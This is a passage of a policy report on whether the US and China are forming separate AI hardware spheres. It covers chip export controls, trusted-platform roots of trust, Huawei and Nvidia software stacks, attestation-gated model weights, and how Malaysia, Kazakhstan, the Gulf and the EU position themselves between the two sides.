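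The ministry called the investigation a countermeasure, so its cause is not in doubt. It defines the danger much as the American car rule does, by the nationality of whoever controls the software. But it covers every foreign maker, and CISTEC warns Japanese companies that they may be affected, which suggests that punishing Washington was not the only aim. Beijing probably chose products it already wanted to replace with Chinese ones.

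The United States and China are also restricting who may inspect equipment, a less noticed part of their quarrel. CISTEC reports that about 75% of the devices the FCC authorises are tested in Chinese laboratories. In 2025 the commission decided to stop recognising laboratories controlled by organisations on American security lists, and in May 2026 it announced a rule against laboratories in countries without a mutual-recognition agreement with the United States. In August China suspended the factory inspections that American certifiers carried out for its compulsory product-safety mark. Each government is therefore already refusing some of the other's inspectors for ordinary electronics, which is a small step towards attested spheres, though it involves no cryptography.

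Washington's suspicion of Chinese technology may lead it to restrict parts used in AI data centres. Roberts (2026) reports in *Trade War* that in August 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese optical transceivers, which send data along fibre at high speed.

### Does any exported chip answer to Beijing?

The strongest form of mirroring would be a Chinese rule that made an Ascend chip in a Malaysian data centre report its location to Chinese authorities, or stop working unless they renewed its licence. No published Chinese law, regulation or draft contains such a rule. There is no public sign of one in any other chip-exporting country except the United States, where the American version is still a bill.

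The closest Chinese measures work through paperwork. The AI draft requires exporters to apply or register before a transfer, and the suspended rare-earth rules would have required foreign sellers to apply for each shipment. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026) describes a June 2026 scheme that improves the handling of reports about illegal mineral exports, but people submit these reports, not devices.

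There is no public evidence that Huawei has built a location check, an operating licence or a kill switch for foreign customers into its Ascend chips. The chips come with a monitoring tool that collects much the same readings as Nvidia's and gives them to whoever runs the machine.

A buyer cannot rule out a hidden function in an Ascend chip any more than in an H20. Beijing could also seek access through the maker, Huawei, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that it would put backdoors in its equipment, but that assurance has the same weakness as Nvidia's. Of the two countries, however, only the United States has a published bill to make exported chips trackable.

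One reason may be that China has little to track. Washington wants location checks because American chips are better than China's and smugglers bring them into China. American firms are not smuggling Huawei's Ascend chips out of countries such as Malaysia, and Huawei's small output mostly goes to buyers in China. Tracking would also make Huawei's chips less appealing to foreign buyers who want to escape American control. China has copied American controls where it holds the scarce goods, so far minerals and increasingly AI models.

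Neither reason is permanent. If Huawei's exports grew, Beijing might want to know whether they reached Taiwan, or to be able to threaten a customer with a shutdown. Retaliation does not need a security use, as the mineral bans showed. Once Congress requires trackable chips, China could impose a requirement of its own, even if it had little use for the data.

How fast China could do this depends on what is already in place. It took more than four years to put its version of the foreign direct product rule into regulations, but it answered the Affiliates Rule in ten days because those regulations already existed. If American estimates of six months to a year for a basic location check are any guide, Huawei could probably build one soon after an order.

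Both governments are making more use of their own companies abroad. China's draft offers near-automatic licences for Chinese-run computing centres overseas. A month later, the American rule on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempted buyers with an American parent company. Neither looks like a copy, since the Chinese draft came first and the American exemption responds to smuggling. Both put a company that the government can command in charge of the machines, which gives the government much of what chip-level access would provide.

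For now, Beijing is holding back. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman promised "necessary measures" in reply the day after Washington announced that rule. But a week later, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

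## What separate American and Chinese AI systems would look like, layer by layer

An attested sphere needs its own AI stack, from chip factories up to models, and an authority to vouch for the hardware. By late 2026 the American and Chinese stacks had separated in some layers but were still mixed in others.

| Layer | American side | Chinese side | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and memory | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SMIC, Huawei's own memory | Foreign machines in Chinese factories, Chinese minerals in the American supply chain |
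| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba | Number formats |
| Root of trust | Makers' keys, international security modules | Makers' keys, Chinese security modules | The modules' command language |
| Firmware | Nvidia signs its own | Huawei supplies its own | Very little |
| Programming software | CUDA | CANN | The open-source tools above them |
| Data centres | Mostly American cloud companies | State telecoms firms and internet companies | Rented machines in South-East Asia |
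| Models | The strongest are closed | Mostly open to download | The downloadable models |

The American side is a coalition, because it depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which scores market shares from raw materials up to applications, concludes that only China has a credible path to supplying most of the stack alone. An American sphere would therefore last only as long as its members agreed on whom to exclude.

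### Factories, memory and chip design

TSMC once made chips for both sides, including the original Ascend 910 in 2019 (Lockwood, *Ascend 910*). It stopped making the 910 after the American rule of 2020, and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, now makes the Ascend series (Fortune, 2026).

Memory is separating too. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) describes Huawei's newest generation, which comes as the 950DT, mainly for training, and the 950PR, for inference. The 950DT has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei developed itself, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's H200.

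The gap in raw computing power is wider. The 950PR peaks at 1,784 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP, the American measure, is 1,784 × 4 ≈ 7,100. That is less than half the H200's 15,800, and Nvidia has since released faster chips.

Quantity is the bigger problem. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei plans to make around 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, far below demand. If all of them matched the 950PR, their combined peak computing power would equal that of about 340,000 H200s, little more than half of the stock reportedly stuck in Hong Kong. Huawei tries to compensate by linking chips into very large clusters, which it says approach the performance of the best American hardware.

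The split in chip design is well advanced. TrendForce, a market researcher, forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall to 21% this year (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). But the two sides' chips handle many of the same number formats. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports MXFP4, a compact format that a group of mostly American firms, including Nvidia, published as an open standard in 2023. A model stored in that format can run on either side's hardware.

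A complete split would require China to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which it cannot yet do. The American coalition would need new sources of the refined minerals and magnets it buys from China.

### The root of trust

Whoever issues a chip's root certificate can vouch for the chip, so the root of trust defines a sphere more than any other layer does. Ordinary computers have had a standard root of trust, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), for about two decades. It is a small security processor, usually on the motherboard. Its maker gives it a pair of keys at the factory, called the endorsement key, which establishes that the module is genuine, as *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

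The TPM also records which software a machine has started. It keeps this record in registers that software can add to but not simply overwrite. At each step the module computes:

new value = hash(old value + measurement of the next piece of software)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing the first program that runs also changes the final value. *SmmPack* (2024) describes another use, called sealing, in which the module stores a secret and releases it only if the registers hold the expected values.

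China did not want to rely on a foreign version of this component. Ye, in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, traces its ban on foreign TPMs to 1999, when it restricted foreign encryption products in general. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, China set up a group in 2006 to develop its own technology and published the specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in December 2007. As of 2015, according to ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), cryptography products, including TPM chips, could be sold in China only if the country's cryptography regulator had certified them. When Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11 in 2021, many Chinese users could not upgrade because their laptops had no such chip.

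The Chinese module needed a separate standard partly because the old TPM could not use Chinese cryptography. Version 1.2 supported only two algorithms, RSA for keys and SHA-1 for hashing, both American (*SvTPM*, 2019). China had its own algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption.

TPM 2.0 solved this by giving every algorithm a number. Commands to the module include the number, so a maker can add an algorithm without rewriting the standard. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) assigns 11 to the American SHA-256 and 18 to the Chinese SM3. The Chinese algorithms are optional, while SHA-256 and the American cipher AES are mandatory in at least one of the group's specifications.

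TPM 2.0 became an international standard in 2015. Both China and the United States voted for it, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015). The standard, ISO (2015), cites Chinese national cryptography standards. China's current TCM standard, the National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), replaced most of the earlier version and based its commands and data structures on the international text. For example, the international standard's TPM2_Load command is called TCM2_Load in the Chinese one.

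One standard can therefore serve two trust systems. Suppose a server in Shanghai with a Chinese module sends an attestation report to a bank in Frankfurt. If the bank's software supports SM2, it can read the report and check that its signature is mathematically valid. But the certificates lead to a Chinese authority, and the bank will reject the report unless that authority is on its list of trusted authorities. Systems in the two spheres could use identical command formats and algorithms and still reject each other's machines because they trust different authorities.

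In 2003 China adopted its own security standard for wireless networks and gave only eleven Chinese companies full access to it. The standard caused a trade dispute with Washington, the international standards body rejected it, and in 2011 China withdrew a second attempt to get it approved. Adding Chinese options to shared standards has worked better. RFC Editor's *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* adds Chinese algorithms to the protocol that secures most websites, because they "are becoming mandatory in China".

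Beijing has also backed down from requiring the module itself in printers and copiers. An early draft of a standard would have made the TCM compulsory, but foreign makers objected to the cost of replacing their TPMs, and the version published in September 2024 made it optional, SESEC reports. A regulator could still make it compulsory without any new technology. In May 2026, ISO marked the part of the international standard that defines data structures for revision, which gives both sides a chance to make the designs more compatible or less.

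These modules are used to verify the server around an AI chip, while the chip has its own root of trust, such as the key Nvidia fuses into a GPU. Each sphere would need rules for both. China's regulators could turn their list of domestic AI chips cleared for sensitive sectors into a list of accepted certificates that machines check automatically. O'Gara and colleagues, who use the initials TCM for any security module of this kind, caution that even a trustworthy module will process false information if another part of the machine supplies it. This applies to both American and Chinese systems.

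### Firmware and programming software

Firmware is the most cleanly divided layer because each chipmaker controls its own. The exception is the Nvidia chips already in Chinese data centres, which accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A strictly separate Chinese system would have to retire these chips or stop updating their firmware.

Programming software is becoming less tied to a particular country's chips. CUDA is Nvidia's collection of tools and ready-made routines for its GPUs, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Most AI developers don't write directly in either, but use open-source frameworks such as PyTorch, which call the routines that suit the chip.

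Moving simple code from Nvidia to Ascend chips can be easy. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model that its developers trained and ran entirely on Ascend chips. They loaded one extra piece of software to redirect the commands meant for Nvidia chips. Fast routines that experts had written specially for GPUs were harder to move. One package did not exist for Ascend, so the team rebuilt the parts of the model that depended on it.

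Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, gives a much less favorable account. He moved two large inference jobs, both built on a DeepSeek model, to a server with 16 older Ascend 910 chips. To get them working, he had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of the serving software. He also had to leave off some features that speed up inference, and low-level faults kept crashing the program under heavy load. The worst kind of bug produced wrong output with no error message. It occurred when he split the model into two successive stages and the second stage received corrupted data.

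After the repairs, the image-reading model matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests, so the chips could do the job correctly. The study covers one machine and does not time the same work on Nvidia hardware, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to move to these chips than of how much speed is lost.

Huawei has since made it easier to move from CUDA to its chips. According to Wccftech, a new version of CANN organises work much as CUDA does. Wccftech also cites a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms plan to use the 950PR more widely, partly for that reason. In September 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei extended TileLang, a language for writing fast AI routines, to Ascend. TileLang also works with CUDA and with AMD and Apple chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), so developers can write code for several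 makers' chips in one language.

Nvidia still has the advantage of being the default. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current model, describes a routine that made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but published only the version for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

Shared software lets a company work in both spheres without writing everything twice, which makes a split less disruptive. But it also encourages a split by making Nvidia easier to abandon, which removes one of the main reasons Chinese companies have resisted Beijing's preference for domestic chips.

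### Data centres

Chinese and American companies run separate data centres at home, but Chinese developers have depended heavily on Nvidia machines rented in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to end these rentals. An early effect is that bankers are reconsidering finance for a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Industry insiders say Chinese firms are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious Chinese ties. They expect such arrangements to be risky and large enough clusters to be hard to find.

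China's domestic capacity could not quickly replace what its companies rent. Huawei has put many of its newest chips into one of the country's largest data centres, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free machines for training. Its rival Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing a model in July.

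To separate fully, China would have to do at home the computing it now rents abroad, and American operators would have to replace Chinese components such as the optical transceivers that Washington has considered banning. The November rule has made the change more urgent for China, but China still lacks the chips to make it.

### Which models Chinese chips have trained

Running a finished model is much easier than training one, and Chinese chips now do it routinely. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and others supported it from the first day, which TrendForce says only Nvidia had done before.

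The evidence gets weaker as the stages of training get more demanding. Post-training adjusts an existing model. A group that included Huawei post-trained the whole of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen city government, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

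Pre-training, which builds a model from raw data, needs far more computing power. Fortune reports that DeepSeek said it used Ascend chips to train V4. *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, a Daily Star article that draws on Reuters, gives a narrower account that is safer to rely on. It reports that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. That same month, the South China Morning Post still described leading Chinese models as reliant on American chips for training.

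Smaller projects have gone further. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Baidu continued pre-training a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips. Alibaba makes the widely used Qwen models and also designs chips, but this does not show that it trained Qwen on them. The improved chips it unveiled in 2025 were for inference.

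The important test is DeepSeek's next model, V5. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes a plan to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware. Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the matter who say that training on Ascend is already under way. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei's chips and the model is competitive, a Chinese sphere could develop leading models without Nvidia, though perhaps only a few at a time.

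### Tying a model to approved chips

A developer could make a model run only on one sphere's hardware by encrypting its weights and controlling who gets the key. This extends the sealing that TPMs already offer, with the model's owner doing the checking from a distance:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends the file to a customer's data centre, where it is useless without the key.
2. The customer's chip creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in a signed attestation report.
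3. The owner's server checks the report: the firmware must be on its approved list, and the chip's certificate must lead to a root that the owner accepts.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key so that only that chip can open it, and sends it over.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, where the customer cannot read them.

Developers have a good commercial reason to release a model's decryption key only to chips on an approved list, since this keeps a customer or hacker from copying a valuable model. The same mechanism separates spheres as soon as the list contains only American or only Chinese roots of trust. A government could order the model's owner to remove a country's chips from the list, which would block the model in data centres abroad without changing any hardware. If the key expired every week, it would work much like an operating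 licence for the chip, except that withholding it would stop only that model, and the chip could still run others.

Key release suits inference better than large training runs because Nvidia's protected mode does not yet extend to clusters of thousands of GPUs. One extracted device key would also be enough for a forged chip to obtain the weights, and the owner could never get them back.

### One company, two offices

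Suppose a Swiss maker of packaging machines has offices in Chicago and Suzhou, and wants the same AI assistant in both to help its engineers diagnose faults. It chooses an American model whose developer lets customers run it on their own servers in encrypted form. The Chicago servers use H200s, so they pass the check and receive the decryption key. The Suzhou servers use Ascend chips. Their report may be genuine and correctly signed, but its signature traces back to a root that is not on the developer's list, so the model stays locked.

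The company could buy H200s for Suzhou, but it would need an American licence and a Chinese import permit, and Beijing wants inference to run on Chinese chips. It could also let Suzhou use the Chicago servers over the internet, at no extra cost until one of the governments objects to the data crossing the border.

So the company downloads an open Qwen model instead and runs the same file in both offices, giving them the same assistant. The Chicago office gets it working quickly. Engineers in Suzhou spend longer patching the serving software. They then run the same test questions on both systems, because a faulty installation can give wrong answers without crashing.

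They still can't treat their servers as one system. An American customer's contract requires proof that its data passes only through approved machines. The customer does not accept the only certificates that can verify the Suzhou servers, so the Chicago office has to handle that customer alone. A Chinese state-owned customer might reject the Chicago servers for the same reason.

### The asymmetric split

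The Swiss company's experience fits the asymmetric split predicted in a Caixin Global commentary, in which hardware divides while models continue to cross borders. The commentary argues that a few companies and governments control chips and the machines that make them, so they can count chips and stop shipments. Nobody can recall the weights of DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi once people around the world have downloaded them, and banning their use would mean policing every developer. Distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, would also be hard to prevent because it leaves almost no trace. The commentary considers this split the worst of both worlds, because each side pays for duplicate hardware and neither gets the security it wanted.

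Governments are worse at stopping chip smuggling than the argument implies. The Hindustan Times report describes several large Chinese clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington is demanding location checks because it has lost track of so many chips.

Closed and open models differ in how easily a government can cut off access. Washington can cut off a closed model, which runs on its developer's machines, more quickly than it can stop a chip. In June 2026 an export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after launch, and the shutdown affected all users. Rhodium Group reports that this strengthened interest in open models, since nobody can revoke access to weights that a user already has. But users still want the strongest closed models for their hardest work, and key release would let developers withhold those models even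 from customers who run them on their own servers.

Open weights are harder to restrict, though a government can keep a model out of its own offices and make its contractors do the same. Hardware is the larger obstacle to using open models. Even V4-Flash, the small model in its family, takes up about 300 GB when compressed, and Yu spread each copy over eight chips. An uncompressed copy that could also read images took all 16. A country without enough chips can freely download the largest models but can't run them for many people, so a split in hardware also limits who benefits from open models.

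Beijing has more power over the flow of open-source models than the argument implies, because it can act before publication. Its draft export controls would license open-source releases of the most advanced models almost automatically, but officials could still refuse a licence. If they did, the weights already abroad would keep working, but at the current pace of AI progress they would be out of date within months.

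## Countries that buy from both sides

The United States and China can each decide what their own companies buy, but third countries will largely determine how many attested spheres form and where their borders lie. A sphere has a border only where its members reject hardware that the other side's authorities vouch for. A data centre in Kazakhstan that accepted both American and Chinese root certificates would belong to neither sphere, and if most countries did the same, the two spheres would overlap too much to count as separate. If most third countries instead bought Nvidia chips on US terms, the Chinese sphere would include little more than China. If the European Union made AI chips with its own root of trust, a third sphere could form.

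A third country can join one sphere, run two separate sets of hardware, build its own, or buy foreign chips but demand a say over their keys and telemetry. Many governments would rather put off the choice. Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters, "We should be able to be part of both," according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

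### Two organisations and a draft letter

Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI models. It began with seven signatories. Ten more joined at a second summit in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Its declaration is not binding. Members get access to shared investment projects, and American officials encourage them to adopt export controls. In June, a looser group of 35 signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which expresses little beyond a "shared vision" with the United States.

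China responded with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, which 29 governments founded in July. Its members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. WAICO deals with standards for governing AI and with helping countries build their own abilities, while Pax Silica deals with physical supply, so AI Central sees no formal contradiction in joining both.

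Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica on 25 June and to the Chinese-led body three weeks later. It has something to offer each side. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Its government has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley", and Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion last year.

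In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" (The Straits Times, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The draft does not name China. It had no date, and Reuters could not find out when, or in what form, Washington meant to send it.

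There is no public evidence that Washington ever sent the letter. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, stated on 9 November that the letter had not gone out and that Kazakhstan was still working with both sides. No one has reported a country leaving either organisation because of the leak. Singapore, one of the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, has said it is considering joining the Chinese-led body.

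The leak may have made the American position more public, though. In October the State Department said that a country "substantively engaging" in rival AI initiatives could not count as a trusted partner, according to Business Standard. This wording is vaguer than the draft's, which objected to membership itself. An official could decide that Kazakhstan's signature in Shanghai is not substantive engagement, and so avoid a quarrel with a large uranium supplier.

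Chip licences have put far more pressure on third countries than the letter has. Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration early, but it is still on the November rule's list of five countries that need an American licence for advanced AI chips.

### Joining one sphere: Malaysia and Singapore

A country that joins the American sphere gets the best chips in return for letting Washington decide which customers its data centres may serve. Malaysia accepted these terms quickly. In June 2025 its trade ministry maintained that data centres were free to choose their tenants under Malaysian law, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). On 18 November 2026, two days after Washington announced the new rule, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told operators that they "must comply with US rules and regulations" or leave, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.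 The same article reports that the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, at about 60 billion ringgit compared with 38 billion from China.

Complying is expensive because much of the industry serves Chinese customers. Natixis, a French bank, estimates that more than 45% of operating data-centre capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants. The Business Times' *Data centre giants in Singapore play down double whammy* reports that figure and a lower one of nearly a third for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia combined. Malaysian industry sources put the Chinese share at about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts. The government can't check these estimates. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, Johari conceded in late November that his ministry did not yet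 have details of operators' customers in China because operators had never had to disclose them.

The rule disrupted supplies and finance within days. Nvidia reportedly told the server makers Dell and Super Micro to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, and regional cloud executives complained that Washington had set a 90-day deadline without explaining how to apply for a licence. Two data-centre companies, DayOne and Firmus Grid, paused their stock-market listings, and a third, AirTrunk, postponed a plan to raise $1.5 billion. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had stopped making new loans to the sector while it reviewed its exposure.

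On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling inquiry, and six related firms. DayOne, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, then told its lenders that it would end its contracts with the unit, which had rented 18 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. By then, Malaysia's investment agency was telling every operator in the country not to serve the seven firms.

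The lasting damage is uncertain. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, and the source said operators had reserved some of the electricity mainly to lock in its price, so part of that capacity might never have been built anyway. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, modelled a worst case in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of ongoing construction. This would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That would hurt the builders and their lenders but is small for an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts also expect Nvidia's halt in shipments, which Singapore's government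 has not confirmed, to be temporary.

The larger weakness of joining is that Washington can change the terms afterwards, so a country that turned away Chinese customers to keep American ones could still lose some of the Americans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards Google, Amazon and Microsoft because the November rule exempts buyers with American parent companies. But in the same month President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga estimates that about 36% of American cloud giants' overseas capacity could move home, which would affect roughly 10% of Malaysia's planned projects, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

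Singapore has tried to keep more distance. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls." In the same answer, quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, he said Singapore was working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He did not explain whether that meant American inspectors, access to records or remote checks on chips. Singapore would then keep American rules out of its own law, but it would let a foreign state police some of the companies on its soil.

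Malaysia, by contrast, is copying American categories into its own law. Its planned disclosure rules will require operators to declare only the GPUs that are subject to American export controls. The rules will still give the Malaysian government its own register, which it can check if an American official claims that chips have vanished from Johor.

### Two sets of hardware, and the Gulf

A country could instead buy Nvidia chips for work that touches American customers and Huawei chips for everything else. This protects it against a cut-off by either side, but it has to pay for spare capacity twice. Suppose two groups of users each need 8,000 chips at their busiest, but at different hours, so that together they never need more than 12,000. They could share 12,000 chips, but separate pools would need 16,000, a third more. The country would also need engineers for both CUDA and CANN, and supporting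 both can take a lot of repair work, as it did when Yu moved DeepSeek models to Ascend chips.

Chinese chips are also difficult to get. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that anyone using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology and without a licence. A company that depends on Nvidia might decide that buying Huawei chips as well is not worth the risk.

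The Gulf offers the clearest evidence on this because Washington has attached conditions to chips there for longer. Saudi Arabia has needed an American licence for advanced AI chips since late 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, and G42, its counterpart in the United Arab Emirates, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not spell out in its announcement. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese equipment because it could not work with both sides.

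Saudi Arabia has found a cheaper way to buy from both sides, by getting different layers of its AI systems from each. In September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, while the kingdom kept its deal for Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan similarly developed its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI and is looking to Nvidia for its data centres. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, thinks even Japan, which is closely aligned with Washington, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

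This mixture adds little expense because open-weight models can run on the machines a buyer already has, and Beijing cannot recall a file that Humain has already downloaded. But the mixture does not protect against Washington, which would still control the supply of chips. A Saudi data centre that lost its licence for new Nvidia hardware could keep its Chinese model but gradually run short of machines to run it on.

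### Building at home: the European Union

The European Union has signed the US-written Pax Silica Declaration while trying to depend less on the United States. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act grew out of an April 2025 plan to at least triple the bloc's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It is also part of a wider push for "technological sovereignty", by which European officials mean the ability to keep important services running without a foreign government's consent.

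The two commitments can coexist, since the declaration is not binding and the new data centres will need the chips whose supply it is meant to secure. The trouble with the plan is that Europe makes no AI chips that rival Nvidia's, so the faster it builds, the more foreign hardware it must buy. A European-owned cloud company in Frankfurt would benefit from keeping its customer records under European law. But its chips would still accept only firmware signed by their American maker, and it would still need the US government's permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

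Making the chips as well would give Europe its own root of trust, but Europe would need factories, memory and packaging that even the largest chip designers struggle to secure. In 2023 the EU set a target of 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors concluded that it would probably reach only 11.7%. That share covers all chips, including the many simple ones in cars and appliances.

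One cheaper step is to adopt RISC-V, an open-source instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). The EU, India and China support it because it lets chip designers work without licences from companies such as Arm and Intel. But an instruction set is only a specification, and someone still has to make the chip. A European RISC-V chip made by TSMC would contain European keys, but the American rule that stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips could also block this one.

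The EU, unlike Malaysia, has something to bargain with. The Dutch government can withhold ASML's EUV machines, which makes it hard to pressure, although American controls also cover some of the parts inside them. Europe can also make good models. In October, France's Mistral released one that outperforms some advanced Chinese models. But Germany, the EU's largest economy, is in a weaker position on chips. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that access to advanced AI in countries such as Germany and Britain "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

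### A say over keys and telemetry

Most countries can neither build their own AI chips nor do without American ones, so their practical concern is what Washington may do through the chips they buy. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), by Jai Vipra, a technology researcher then at a Brazilian law school, presents the importing countries' objection. Vipra starts from the fact that every leading AI chip depends on American technology somewhere, which lets Washington make built-in controls a condition of export without asking anyone. Once the controls exist, a foreign government can monitor computing in the importing country and perhaps shut it down, and the people affected cannot vote in that government's elections.

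She adds that powers of this kind tend to spread beyond their original purpose, which researchers call function creep. A check introduced to catch smugglers could later be used to favour American companies over local ones. The checks would also run in only one direction. A buyer in Brazil cannot confirm that the United States isn't keeping unmonitored chips for itself, and the Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips, so data centres in the United States would be exempt.

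Supporters of the Chip Security Act usually reply that Washington would have less reason to refuse Malaysia more chips if it could check that the earlier ones were still there. CNAS also argued that on-chip mechanisms could make new international agreements possible, because states could verify each other's AI work instead of relying on trust. Vipra disagrees because she thinks states need some trust before they can reach such agreements.

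The reply is persuasive about access to chips if Washington keeps its side of the bargain, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Humain and G42 did get chips after accepting security and reporting conditions, though reporting is not the same as a mechanism inside the chip. Buyers in South-East Asia have not been similarly rewarded. In November, Singapore asked for "trusted access" for its companies, which is close to what the supporters promise, but Washington has not publicly offered it. The reply would be stronger if the Commerce Department gave quick licences to data centres whose chips passed regular location checks.

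Even then it would not meet the part of Vipra's objection that concerns who is in charge. More chips do not give Malaysia any influence over when a check becomes a shutdown. For that, a buyer would need specific rights:

- to run some of the landmark servers that time its chips' replies, and to see the results;
- to store telemetry at home and release it to Washington only on request;
- to receive notice before the maker revokes a chip's certificate;
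- to approve any order that would slow or stop a chip.

Running ten landmark servers would cost only $250,000 a year, at the published estimate of $25,000 each. A buyer's government would find it much harder to secure the right to approve a shutdown, because Nvidia's chips check only Nvidia's signature. Nvidia would have to redesign them to require a second signature from that government, which could then also hold up urgent security fixes. Without the redesign, the government would have only Nvidia's promise to seek its approval, and Washington could order Nvidia to break that promise.

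No country is publicly known to have won such rights. A small buyer has little to offer in exchange, though a group would have more. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has urged South-East Asian governments to coordinate their response to the November rule. Washington could weaken such a group by offering one member easier licences, and the members compete with each other for data centres. Washington also has the least reason to grant a veto over shutdowns to the places where it most suspects smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore. Kazakhstan, whose uranium American reactors already use, could perhaps bargain alone.

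## Whether rival governments could trust the same chip

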